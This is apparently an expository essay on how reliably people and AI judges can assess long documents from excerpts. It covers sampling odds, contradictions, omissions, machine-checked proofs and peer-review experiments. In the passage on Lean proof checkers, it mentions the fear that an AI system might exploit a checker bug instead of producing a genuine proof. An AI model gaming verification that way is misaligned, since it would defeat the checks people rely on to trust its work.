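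The other studies are less similar to the official's problem. Krishna and colleagues used very short texts, the raters who judged lessons watched for 40 minutes, and the comparison of book openings with full books used a computer program as the reader.

An experiment on long works would take many hours of reading but is possible. Researchers could collect 40 AI-written reports of 300 pages and, for each report, have one person read 30 random pages and two others read everything. The second full reader is needed to measure how much full readers disagree, which limits how closely any excerpt score can match theirs. At 250 words a minute, the full readings would take 800 hours and the excerpts 40. If the correlation between excerpt and full scores were 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.65 to 0.89, which is precise enough to tell a useful method from a poor one. If the readers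 also checked every page's figures and sources, the full readings would take 4,000 hours.

Organizations that already read some long works in full could get similar evidence with much less work. Before one person reads a whole report, another could score 30 random pages of it, and neither would see the other's verdict until both had finished. This would add about an hour of reading per report, or five hours with checking.

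## Faults that no single passage shows

Even if 30 pages always gave the same average score as all 300, the official could miss serious faults that only show when a reader compares pages. The water report, for example, gives conflicting counts of homes on pages 40 and 260, but a reader who saw only one of those pages could fairly give that page full marks.

Omissions, like the report's failure to consider relining the pipes, also don't make any single page look wrong. Repetition is just as hard to see from one excerpt, because if four chapters each explain the dangers of lead in nearly the same words, a reader who samples only one will find it useful. An argument can also have a gap even when each chapter is correct. Suppose chapter 2 shows that mains over 80 years old burst often, and chapter 9 gives an accurate price for replacing every main over 50 years old. The report never shows that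 mains between 50 and 80 years old need replacing.

Novels have similar faults. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) lists five kinds of plot hole: contradictions of established facts, behaviour that doesn't fit a character's motives, factual errors such as anachronisms, impossible events, and unresolved storylines. A reader can often spot an anachronism in one passage, but has to reach the end to know that a storyline was never resolved.

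They define a contradiction formally. Let *F* be the set of all statements that are true in the story. A statement *φ* in *F* is a continuity error if the others imply that it is false:

*F* without *φ* ⟹ not *φ*

Nobody can tell from one page alone whether it contradicts the rest of the work. Even when a reader finds a contradiction, the two passages don't show which one is wrong. If page 40 gives a figure as 60,000 and page 260 gives the same figure as 90,000, the reader needs outside evidence to learn which is wrong.

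### The chance of reading both pages

A random sample of 30 pages includes page 40 with probability 30/300. If it does, 29 of the other 299 pages are also in the sample, so the chance that it includes both pages is:

(30/300) × (29/299) = 0.0097, or about 1%

Counting pairs gives the same answer. The report has 44,850 pairs of pages, and 30 pages contain only 435 of them.

| Random pages read | Chance of reading one given page | Both pages of a given pair | All three of a given trio |
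|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 150 | 50% | 25% | 12% |
| 270 | 90% | 81% | 73% |

An official who reads half the report has a 50% chance of reading an isolated fault but only a 25% chance of reading both of the passages that contradict each other. A report with many contradictions can therefore look consistent to someone who reads only a sample. If 20 separate pairs of pages conflict, a sample of 30 pages has about an 18% chance of including both pages of at least one pair.

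Searching the text improves these odds. If the official searches the whole report for every important figure in the sample, reading either page 40 or page 260 is enough, and the chance of that is 19%. This works only if the official thinks to search for the number of homes and the two pages use similar words.

The distance between the conflicting passages also matters. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, had AI systems write stories of up to about 10,000 words and used another to find contradictions. Conflicting statements about places were on average 31% of the story's length apart, and conflicting names 23%, which would be 93 and 70 pages in the water report. Slips in narrative perspective were only 5% apart, or 14 pages.

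Auditors avoid reading pages in blocks when estimating averages, but blocks are better than single pages for finding contradictions between nearby pages. If two contradictory passages are 14 pages apart, a randomly placed block of 30 pages contains both about 6% of the time, compared with 1% for 30 pages drawn singly. If the passages are 70 pages apart, a 30-page block can't contain both.

Reading only the first half of a work misses many contradictions too. In *When Stories Evolve* (2026), AI agents told stories over 20 steps. Stopping after ten would have missed 37% of the contradictions seen by step 20 in one group of models and 56% in another. If the conflicting passages were scattered at random, the first half would contain both sides of only a quarter of the contradictions and miss the other 75%. The actual figures were lower partly because some stories soon contradicted facts about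 the world that the agents had received at the start.

### Why a large sample can hide an omission

The official cannot tell from any single page that the report omits relining. Not finding it is weak evidence of an omission when most of the report is unread.

Suppose the official thinks there is an even chance that the report omits relining, and that if the report does cover it, it does so on a single page. After 30 random pages with no mention of relining, the probability of an omission rises only from 50% to 53%. It reaches 67% after 150 pages and 91% after 270.

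Searching for "relining" would take seconds, but the report might use another term, or mention relining once without comparing its cost. The official must also know that relining exists to search for it. Someone who didn't know could read all 300 pages without noticing that anything was missing.

### What tracked readers' ratings of novels

If plot matters to readers as much as prose does, a judge of novels needs some knowledge of the whole book. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories*, tested several ways of giving an AI judge that knowledge. Their collection, LongStoryEval, contains 340,000 reader reviews and covers 600 novels published between 2024 and January 2025, averaging 121,000 tokens with a maximum of 397,000. They used each book's average Goodreads rating as the standard for the AI's judgments.

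Yang and Jin compared four ways of judging a book:

- Chapter by chapter: the model scores each chapter after reading it and a summary of the plot so far, and the book's score is the average.
- Updating: the model revises its review and scores after each chapter.
- Summary: the model judges a summary of the plot, an analysis of the characters and some excerpts that show the writing style.
- One pass: the model reads the whole book and then scores it.

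They tested the first three methods on 150 books, but tested one-pass reading only on a subset of books that fit within the models' limit of 128,000 tokens. The table gives Kendall's tau between the models' overall scores and readers' ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Method | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter by chapter | 15.2 | 15.1 |
| Updating | 10.9 | 11.6 |
| Summary with excerpts | 13.4 | 14.4 |
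| One pass (subset of books) | 5.5 | 4.8 |

All these correlations are low. A tau of 0.152 means that GPT-4o put about 58% of pairs of books in the same order as readers did, compared with 50% for guessing. With 150 books, chance alone typically moves a figure on this scale by about 5 points, which is more than any difference between the first three methods. However, updating did worse than the other two with all six models that Yang and Jin compared.

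In one study, a model that judged the early chapters favorably tended to keep that judgment even if later chapters had problems, and unfavorable early judgments also tended to persist. Raters who watched the two halves of a lesson in order showed a similar tendency.

The poor results for one-pass reading probably reflect the limits of the models, which often wrote criticism generic enough to fit many books. Their training data ended before 2024, and current models handle long texts much better. The success of the chapter-by-chapter method doesn't show that a few chapters are enough, because the model read every chapter with the earlier plot as context.

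NovelCritique, a small model that Yang and Jin trained on 176,000 reviews of the other 450 books, did best. Its tau was 27.7 on the same scale, which means it put about 64% of pairs in the right order. It judged each novel from a summary and excerpts, so learning what readers like helped more than any change in how the general models processed the text.

Yang and Jin also correlated the scores for each aspect of a book with its overall rating.

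| Aspect scored | GPT-4o, chapter by chapter | GPT-4o, summary | NovelCritique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot and structure | 14.3 | 15.3 | 27.1 |
| Characters | 16.7 | 17.8 | 27.0 |
| Themes | 10.4 | 7.2 | 24.3 |
| Writing and language | 10.2 | 4.5 | 24.1 |
| World-building and setting | 7.9 | 5.0 | 18.3 |
| Emotional impact | 9.7 | 12.6 | 27.8 |
| Enjoyment and engagement | 9.1 | 11.8 | 21.1 |
| Meeting readers' expectations | 14.1 | 14.0 | 25.5 |

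Among the more objective aspects, plot and characters tracked ratings best. Writing, the aspect easiest to judge from an excerpt, tracked them less closely, especially when GPT-4o saw only selected paragraphs. Yang and Jin suggest that most of the books are written about equally well. Publishers and editors reject much of the worst prose, so the remaining differences in writing may be too small to predict ratings.

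This is some evidence that a few pages are a poor basis for choosing among competent novels. But the models may be better at judging plots than prose, and the differences between aspects are small for a sample of 150 books. Goodreads ratings also measure how much people liked a book, and readers may love a novel whose dates don't add up, whereas the official can't overlook an error in the number of homes.

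### Finding contradictions in long texts

*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) cites psychological research from the 1990s showing that people struggle to notice contradictions in unfamiliar factual texts, especially when the contradictory passages are far apart. An official reading about water mains for the first time is likely to have the same difficulty.

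Li and colleagues built a checker that first picks out passages likely to contain contradictions, such as those with dates, distances or descriptions of people. It then compares these passages in pairs and quotes both when they conflict, so a person can check the finding without rereading the story.

To test the checker, the researchers had an AI system write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate inconsistencies. The checker found 55% of them, and 88% of its findings were correct. Two professional writers of online novels read the same stories and found an average of 14% (the paper also gives a figure of 17%).

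The comparison is probably unfair to people. The writers earned a dollar a story and finished all 200 within two days. At 8,000 words a story, the reading alone would have taken over 100 hours, so either the stories were much shorter or the writers skimmed.

A smaller test, in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), used ordinary AI-written stories. An automatic judge checked 36 stories for types of inconsistency that human assessors had also looked for. It found four of the five cases they confirmed and raised four false alarms. Five cases are too few to estimate a miss rate. Half of the judge's eight findings were wrong, but that would be tolerable if each took only a few minutes to check.

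Contradictions are harder to detect in longer texts. Ahuja and colleagues edited short stories so that the later acts contradicted a fact from the first act. On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, almost all the models they tested in 2025 did little better than chance at telling whether a story had a contradiction. Newer models do better, but the water report is about 150,000 words long, at least 15 times as long as the stories Li and colleagues used.

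Summaries don't solve the problem. Ahuja and colleagues' best detector found plot holes over 50% more often in AI-written summaries than in the original stories. So a contradiction in a summary of the water report might not be in the report itself, and a summary could also leave out one of two conflicting figures.

A checker looking for contradictions needs the whole text, even when it is judging only part of it. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) describes a test of a story's final chapters in which the checker also receives all the earlier text. *GoLongRL* (2026), which trains models to use long texts, includes exercises in which locating contradictions requires the full document, while finding violations of a specific rule requires only part of it.

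### Finding what is missing

AI judges detect omissions less reliably than false statements. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on notes of medical consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They corrected existing notes against transcripts of the consultations, made pairs of notes that differed in one fact, and gave the judges the transcripts. When the researchers had added or altered a fact, the judges scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on how the judge worked. When the researchers had removed a fact, the judges scored the faulty note lower in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

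Rewording the instructions or taking votes among several verdicts didn't help much. Fox and colleagues explain that an omission "leaves no text to point at". They had more success when the AI system first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version detected 25% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 3% of complete notes. Another detected 37%, with 6% false alarms. Both still missed most omissions, and they failed when another part of the note restated the missing fact. (Fox works at Composo, an AI evaluation company.)

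The weakness also appears outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could find lines removed from poems, number sequences and code changes when shown both the original and the shortened version. Even with both versions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an F1 score of only about 70%. Three models did far better at finding inserted lines. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores considerably, perhaps because it gave the models something to notice. These models are now old, but the medical results from 2026 show that the problem persists.

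People may not share it to the same degree. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But doctors know what a medical note should contain, while an official with no engineering training doesn't know what belongs in a water report.

The water report also has no transcript to compare it with. A handbook's list of repair methods could be used instead. A list from the AI system that wrote the report would be riskier, because the system might leave out relining there too.

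### Turning whole-document faults into local ones

The author of a long work can make it easier to check. Suppose the water report opens with a table of shared figures, including the number of homes on the old mains, and every later page cites the table entry for each figure it uses. A reader can then find the wrong 90,000 by comparing page 260 with the table, without seeing page 40. The chance of finding it by reading 30 random pages rises from 1% to 10%. Software that compared every cited figure with the table would be even more thorough.

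An outline similarly helps the official check the argument. If each of 30 chapters begins with a one-sentence summary of what it establishes, the official can read all 30 sentences in a few minutes and look for gaps between them. The official then reads a few chapters to check whether they support their summaries, because an AI system can write a convincing outline for a report whose chapters don't support it.

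A dependency list is more precise. It numbers every important conclusion and lists the claims it relies on. For example, the recommendation to replace all mains over 50 years old might rely on claims about their burst rate and the costs of replacement and repair. The official checks whether those claims would justify the recommendation if they were true, then checks the claims themselves. If the burst rate covers only mains over 80 years old, the official can easily see that it doesn't support replacing those between 50 and 80.

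To catch omissions, the commissioning city can list the required topics and ask the author to give a page number for each. The official then looks at the page given for relining.

Programmers use tests in the same way, and a computer runs them after every change. The water report could come with a spreadsheet that multiplies the cost per household by the number of homes and shows a warning if the result doesn't match the total. Such tests catch only faults that somebody anticipated.

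Checking a short text against evidence already gathered can be very reliable. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026), a trained model that received the relevant evidence with each report flagged 97.7% of the 262 inconsistent cases and only 0.6% of the consistent ones. It did almost as well on omissions as on contradictions. But these reports are short, and gathering the evidence would be most of the work of checking a 300-page report.

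Listing a report's dependencies turns a fault between distant pages into a single broken link, but a sample will probably still miss it. If one of 200 links is broken, a random sample of 30 will miss it 85% of the time. The greater advantage of the list is that a computer can sometimes check every link.

### Proofs that a computer checks

This approach goes furthest in mathematics. In a proof written in the programming language Lean, each step must follow from definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks every step, as reliably at the end of a long proof as at the start. An argument that depends on thousands of distant results thus becomes a long series of small checks.

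On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge made with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one at two minutes a page would take over 8,000 hours, or about four working years.

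Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after four checks. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

1. Experts had already examined Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people processed the code on their own computers without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement and not some other one.
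4. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Checking a proof with several programs guards against bugs in any one of them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people feared an AI system might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner hasn't seen an AI agent try this without being asked to. Breitner also wrote one of the programs that checked the Riemann proof, and it comes with a formal proof of its correctness.

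Torres contrasts Alpöge's proof with a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which another mathematician posted on someone else's behalf on the day of Alpöge's announcement. A person had written the draft in ordinary mathematical prose, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems. The draft was less than 1% as long as the written versions of Alpöge's proof, but no program could certify it.

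People still have to read the statement of a theorem, because a computer can't tell whether it expresses what the author meant. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

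The statement can also be long. For the classification of finite simple groups, another result that an AI system has proved in Lean, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of one important family of groups. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily assume so.

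Producing such proofs has become much easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) offers instructions that any mathematician with access to a leading AI model can use to check their own papers. The official could use similar tools to check whether the total cost in the water report follows from the assumptions, but not whether 60,000 homes are on the old mains or whether the contractor quoted $410 million.

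### Proofs that a few random bits can test

The Lean checkers read everything, but the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, from the early 1990s, shows that this isn't necessary in principle. An author can rewrite any formal proof so that a checker needs to read only a small, fixed number of randomly chosen bits (0s and 1s), however long the proof is.

The checker always accepts a correct proof in the new form. If the statement is false, the checker rejects any proof offered for it with at least some fixed probability, such as one half. At that rate, ten independent checks would all accept a false proof less than once in 1,000 times.

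The rewriting works by spreading every error over much of the text. A simple way is to record, for every group of bits in the original, whether the number of 1s is even (0) or odd (1). The table shows the result for two three-bit texts that differ only in the last bit.

| Original text | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bits 1, 2 | Bits 1, 3 | Bits 2, 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
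| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The originals differ in one of their three bits, but the new versions differ in four of their seven entries. For longer texts too, changing any one bit changes about half of the entries, so a checker who compares one random entry will notice the change about half the time.

A checker has no correct version of the proof to compare with, so it tests the proof's rules instead. Suppose each rule requires some group of bits to contain an even number of 1s. The checker tosses a coin for each rule to decide whether to include it. It combines the chosen rules into one rule about a single group, dropping any bit that appears in an even number of them, and looks up that group in the table. If any of the original rules is broken, the combined rule fails half the time, however many rules there are.

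An author could cheat by filling the table with convenient answers, so the checker also tests whether random entries agree. For example, the entries for bit 1 and bit 2 determine the entry for bits 1 and 2 together. Real proofs need more complicated rules and a second table. This simple encoding is also far too long to use, since a text of 300 bits would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. The full theorem uses much shorter encodings, though they are still longer than the original proof.

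None of this works for ordinary prose. The encoding relies on exact rules for whether each step is valid, and there are no such rules for whether a chapter on burst pipes justifies a recommendation to replace them. If the official translated the water report into bits and encoded those, the false $41 million would be spread over half of the entries, but the entries would all be consistent with each other. The checker would test only whether the encoding is correct, so it would miss that the contractor quoted $410 million.

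The checker must also know the whole statement the proof is meant to establish. For a theorem this may be a line or two, but for the water report it would include every assumption about pipes, prices and people, and the official would have to check whether those assumptions are true. A report that omits relining could still contain a correct proof that replacement is the cheapest of the options it lists.

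## How reliable a full reading is: evidence from peer review

Every test of partial inspection uses the judgment from a full reading as the right answer. But two people who read all 300 pages of the water report might judge it differently, and then no score based on an excerpt could match both. They might also both overlook the false $41 million figure, and then an official who missed it after reading 30 pages would seem to have judged the report correctly.

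The best evidence on how often this happens comes from peer review, in which experts read a scientific paper and advise a journal or conference on whether to publish it. An official who read the whole water report would probably do worse than these reviewers, because papers are far shorter and reviewers usually know the subject.

### What reviewers do and how long they take

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the 2021 review form from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. On the form, reviewers summarize a paper, assess its originality, quality, clarity and significance, rate it from 1 to 10, and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. A reviewer who chooses 3 for confidence is "fairly confident" but also accepts the statement "Math/other details were not carefully checked". So a reviewer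 can read a whole paper and recommend it without carefully checking its proofs.

In a survey that *Scientific sinkhole* reports, researchers spent a median of four hours on a first review, and the middle half spent three to six. Reviewers in a trial at the BMJ, a British medical journal, averaged just under two hours, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. Reviewers for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, spent longer, with a median of eight hours and a range from three to 32, according to Reinstein (2025) in *Inside The Unjournal*. Four hours on a ten-page paper is 24 minutes a page, and at that pace the water report would take 120 hours.

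Reviewers may also be putting less effort into each paper. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) shows that at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, reviews have become shorter and reviewers less confident since 2022. Submissions grew over the same period, but other things changed too, so the growth may not be the cause.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

The most direct way to test a reader is to plant errors and count how many they find. In 1998 Fiona Godlee of the BMJ and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. None of the 221 who responded found more than five errors, and 16% didn't find any. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers didn't improve their reviews.

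In the same year, Baxt and colleagues sent an invented manuscript with ten major errors to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. Two-thirds of those who replied didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 BMJ reviewers. Each reviewer received three papers in turn, with nine major and five minor errors in each paper.

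| Trial | Reviewers taking part | Major errors planted | Typical number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| Baxt and colleagues | about 200 | 10 | 3 to 4 (about a third) |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 418 to 522 for each paper | 9 | 2.58 (29%) |
| Second paper | | 9 | 2.71 (30%) |
| Third paper | | 9 | 3.0 (33%) |

(The first row is a median and the others are averages.)

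These rates are close to the 27% that Thelin and colleagues found for individual reviewers in software inspections. If each reviewer detects 29% of the errors, three reviewers working separately would together miss at least 36% of them.

Who does the reading also matters a great deal. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the number of errors reviewers found in the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9. It would have been about 1.4 if all reviewers were equally careful, so some must have been much more thorough than others.

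The error reviewers found most often was biased randomization, meaning that the researchers hadn't assigned patients to treatments fairly by chance. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper had found it, compared with less than 40% of the others. Finding the error may have persuaded reviewers to reject the paper, or reviewers who already disliked the paper may have looked harder. A trial at two orthopaedic journals supports the second explanation. Reviewers there received one of two versions of a manuscript, with identical methods sections. They found an average of 0.85 errors in the version that reported no difference between treatments and 0.41 in the version that reported a benefit, and they gave the methods higher marks in the version that reported a benefit.

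Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones, but the evidence from real manuscripts is no more encouraging. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites research in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomized trials. Many such deficiencies are omissions, which are hard to notice in any long work.

Training reviewers helps a little, but not for long. Schroter and colleagues gave some reviewers a face-to-face course and others a self-taught package. ASAPbio, a non-profit that promotes open peer review, notes that both groups then found significantly more major errors than untrained reviewers, but that the benefit was no longer apparent after six months. Trained reviewers spent no more time on a paper but were more likely to recommend rejection. Cochrane, which summarizes medical evidence, reviewed ten studies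 and concluded that training may slightly improve the detection of errors.

### Two committees that judged the same papers

Two reviewers could miss the same errors and still give a paper the same score, so whether reviewers agree on scores is a separate question from whether they catch errors. NeurIPS has tested agreement twice. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as chairs of the 2014 conference and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and had two separate committees review each one. The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with more papers, and didn't tell the reviewers that a second committee existed.

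| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The committees agreed on about three-quarters of the papers, but mostly about which to reject. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2021 committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with the 35% expected if they had chosen at random. The 23% understates the disagreement because it counts 118 papers as agreements that were withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27%.

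Committees agreed least about the best papers. In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. Someone who asks an AI system for ten reports has the same difficulty picking the best one, even after reading all ten.

Many of these disagreements were about borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of the disputed papers to read the other committee's reviews. In 48% of the replies, they said the paper could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee was right. But in some cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. One committee also referred 23 papers for ethics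 review and the other referred 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

Cortes and Lawrence tried to find out where the differences come from. They divided each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general strictness + the reviewer's own opinion of the paper

The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After scores were adjusted for strictness, half of their variation therefore came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. Cortes and Lawrence don't find this surprising, because reviewers have to judge qualities such as novelty as well as rigour.

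They also regard this 50% as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between committees. But 0.50 is the expected correlation between two individual reviews, and each committee had at least three reviewers. Averaging three opinions reduces their variance from 1.27 to 0.42, so the committees' averages should have correlated at 1.28 / (1.28 + 0.42), or 0.75. That is well above 0.55, even allowing for chance.

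Reviewers on the same committee thus seem to agree with each other more than with outsiders, possibly because they read each other's comments and adjust their scores. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, gives this as a reason why estimates based on published scores make reviewing look more consistent than it is. Huang estimates from nine years of ICLR reviews that two committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers, and finds no clear trend over time. Discussion didn't bring the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 much closer, as the correlation between them was 0.575 before it and 0.586 afterwards. To find out how reliable its readers are, the city should therefore compare people who haven't discussed the report.

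### The ceiling on how well an excerpt can do

Disagreement between people who read the whole work limits how closely any excerpt score can match a full reading. Let *x* be a score from an excerpt and *y* a score from a full reading. Each consists of a stable part, the average score many independent readers of the same pages would give, and an error specific to the reader. A score's reliability, *R*, is the share of its variance that comes from the stable part, and it equals the correlation between scores from two independent readings of the same pages.

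If the errors in *x* and *y* are unrelated, they add nothing to the covariance, which comes only from the stable parts. But they do add to the variances. If *ρ* is the correlation between the stable parts, dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives:

*r* = *ρ* × √(*R*ₓ × *R*ᵧ)

Since *ρ* can't exceed 1, *r* can't exceed √(*R*ₓ × *R*ᵧ).

In the example of 300-page reports that differ moderately in quality, the variance between reports was 25, and reading only 30 random pages added a sampling error with a variance of 12. The correlation between excerpt and whole was 0.82, assuming that readers make no errors. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, calculate that to match the 2014 NeurIPS results, the error variance of a single review must be 2.45 times the variance in quality. If officials disagree as much as NeurIPS reviewers, the error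 variance of a single official's reading would therefore be about 61.

| Readers for each judgment | Correlation between two full readings | Correlation between an excerpt and a full reading |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Three | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Any number who make no errors | 1.00 | 0.82 |

With three readers, the reliability of the excerpt score is 0.64 and that of the full reading is 0.55. The ceiling is √(0.64 × 0.55), or about 0.60, and multiplying it by 0.82 gives the 0.49 in the table. Most of the shortfall comes from noise in the readings rather than from the 270 unread pages. Even a second full reading, which covers ten times as many pages as the excerpt, would have a correlation of only 0.55 with the first, so a correlation of 0.49 doesn't show that 30 pages are a poor guide to the report.

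A city that wants to know a report's average quality should therefore divide the reading among several officials. In the same example, if one official reads all 300 pages in ten hours, the official's score correlates at 0.54 with the report's true quality. If ten officials each spend an hour on a different random sample of 30 pages, their average score correlates at 0.88. The calculation assumes that people who read excerpts make no more errors than full readers, which is optimistic because excerpt readers lack context. It also doesn't account for contradictions between distant pages. If one official reads page 40 and another reads page 260, neither might notice that the two pages conflict.

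### Agreement between readers who miss the same fault

The ceiling applies only when readers' errors are unrelated. If the readers all overlook the same thing, their scores can agree more closely than the formula allows and still be wrong.

Readers who miss most faults will often agree, even without a shared blind spot. Suppose 100 reports each contain one serious fault, and a reader who reaches it has a 30% chance of noticing it, as in the BMJ trial. Two full readers will both miss the fault in 49 reports and both find it in nine, so they agree on 58. A reader of 30 random pages finds the fault in only three reports. That reader and a full reader will both miss it in about 68 and both find it in about one, so they agree on 69.

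By this measure, the excerpt reader agrees with a full reader more often than a second full reader does, even though the excerpt reader misses 97% of the faults. Agreement with a full reading is therefore a bad way to test how well an inspection finds isolated faults. A better test uses faults whose locations the researchers already know, as in the planted-error trials.

Cortes and Lawrence likewise point out that if both committees chose papers by the number of references, they would agree perfectly and still be wrong. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to the 2014 submissions to see whether high scores had identified good papers. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.05, which isn't significantly different from zero. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations.

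"Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review: Revisiting the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment" concludes that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. However, the accepted papers had all scored fairly high, and this narrow range lowers the correlation between scores and citations, as it does for water reports of similar quality. Citations are also a rough measure of quality and have little to do with whether a proof is correct.

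### Rejecting papers after a partial review

Some conferences and funders already decide part of their submissions without a full review. The best evidence comes from AAAI, an AI conference. In 2021, it first gave each of 7,133 papers two reviews. Arbuzov and colleagues report that it then rejected the 2,615 papers that both reviewers confidently recommended rejecting, and gave the rest at least four reviews in total. A natural experiment suggested that only 2.9% of the early rejections, about 76 papers, would otherwise have been accepted.

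For comparison, a second committee at NeurIPS in 2021 accepted 14.9% of the papers that the first had rejected after a complete review. The conferences differ, but AAAI's early rejections look safe because the organizers chose only clear cases. AAAI saved effort by using fewer reviewers, not by having them read less of each paper.

There is less evidence about reading only part of a paper. In 2020 NeurIPS rejected 11% of submissions after senior reviewers skimmed them, then dropped the practice because of complaints. In 2021 ASPLOS, a computer systems conference, had reviewers read two-page abstracts and advanced about 55% of papers to full review. Its chairs acknowledged that a flawed paper with a strong abstract could advance.

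Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation began asking for four-page preliminary proposals in 2012. About three-quarters went no further, and the success rate of full proposals rose from 15–17% to 28–34%. With the same money and fewer full proposals, the rate would have risen even if the panels had chosen at random, so the rise doesn't show that they chose well. It's also unclear whether the change saved time. Reviewers' workload fell by 26% in one division and 18% in the other, but it also fell by 24% in comparable programmes that hadn't changed their rules.

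Arbuzov and colleagues propose that conferences go further. An AI system would draft a short summary of each paper, and the paper's authors would correct it. Twenty people would then each rank the summary against nine others, and only the best 30% of papers would receive three full reviews. In a simulation, this process took 3.4 hours of experts' time per paper instead of six. It accepted 95.5% of the papers whose true quality ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% under the present system.

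The method does well because averaging twenty quick judgments removes more noise than averaging three slow ones, as with the ten officials who read 30 pages each. But the simulation assumes that a summary reveals a paper's quality as well as the full text does, and that ranking a summary involves no more error than a full review. Nobody has measured either. When the researchers tripled the error in the rankings, the 95.5% fell to 85.8%, which is still better than the current system. A summary can't reveal a mistake that its authors haven't noticed, however many people rank it. Only the three full reviewers could catch such a mistake, and at the BMJ's detection rate, all three would miss it about a third of the time.

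### Predicting decisions from a paper's appearance

A computer program can predict some of a committee's decisions from little information. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained AI models on thousands of anonymized papers and tested whether the models could tell accepted papers from rejected ones. Half of the papers in each test had been accepted, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

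| What the program used | Accuracy on ICLR papers |
|---|---|
| Simple features, such as length and number of references to figures | 61.1% |
| The text without figures | 66.0% |
| All pages shrunk into a single image | 66.1% |
| An image of each page | 68.3% |
| Estimated limit for any program | 80.2% |

The program did almost as well with the single image as with the separate pages, even though an AI model could read only about 30% of the text in the image, compared with 80% on the separate pages. The program must therefore have relied heavily on layout, figures and general appearance, or on the text that remained readable.

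The estimated limit comes from the NeurIPS experiments. If a paper has probability *p* of acceptance by a randomly chosen committee, two committees disagree about it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Konan and colleagues chose a distribution of *p* that matched the acceptance and disagreement rates in 2021, then calculated how often a program given every paper's *p* would be right. Even this program would often be wrong about papers near the borderline. Konan and colleagues treat the estimated limit as a rough guide because it depends on a single experiment.

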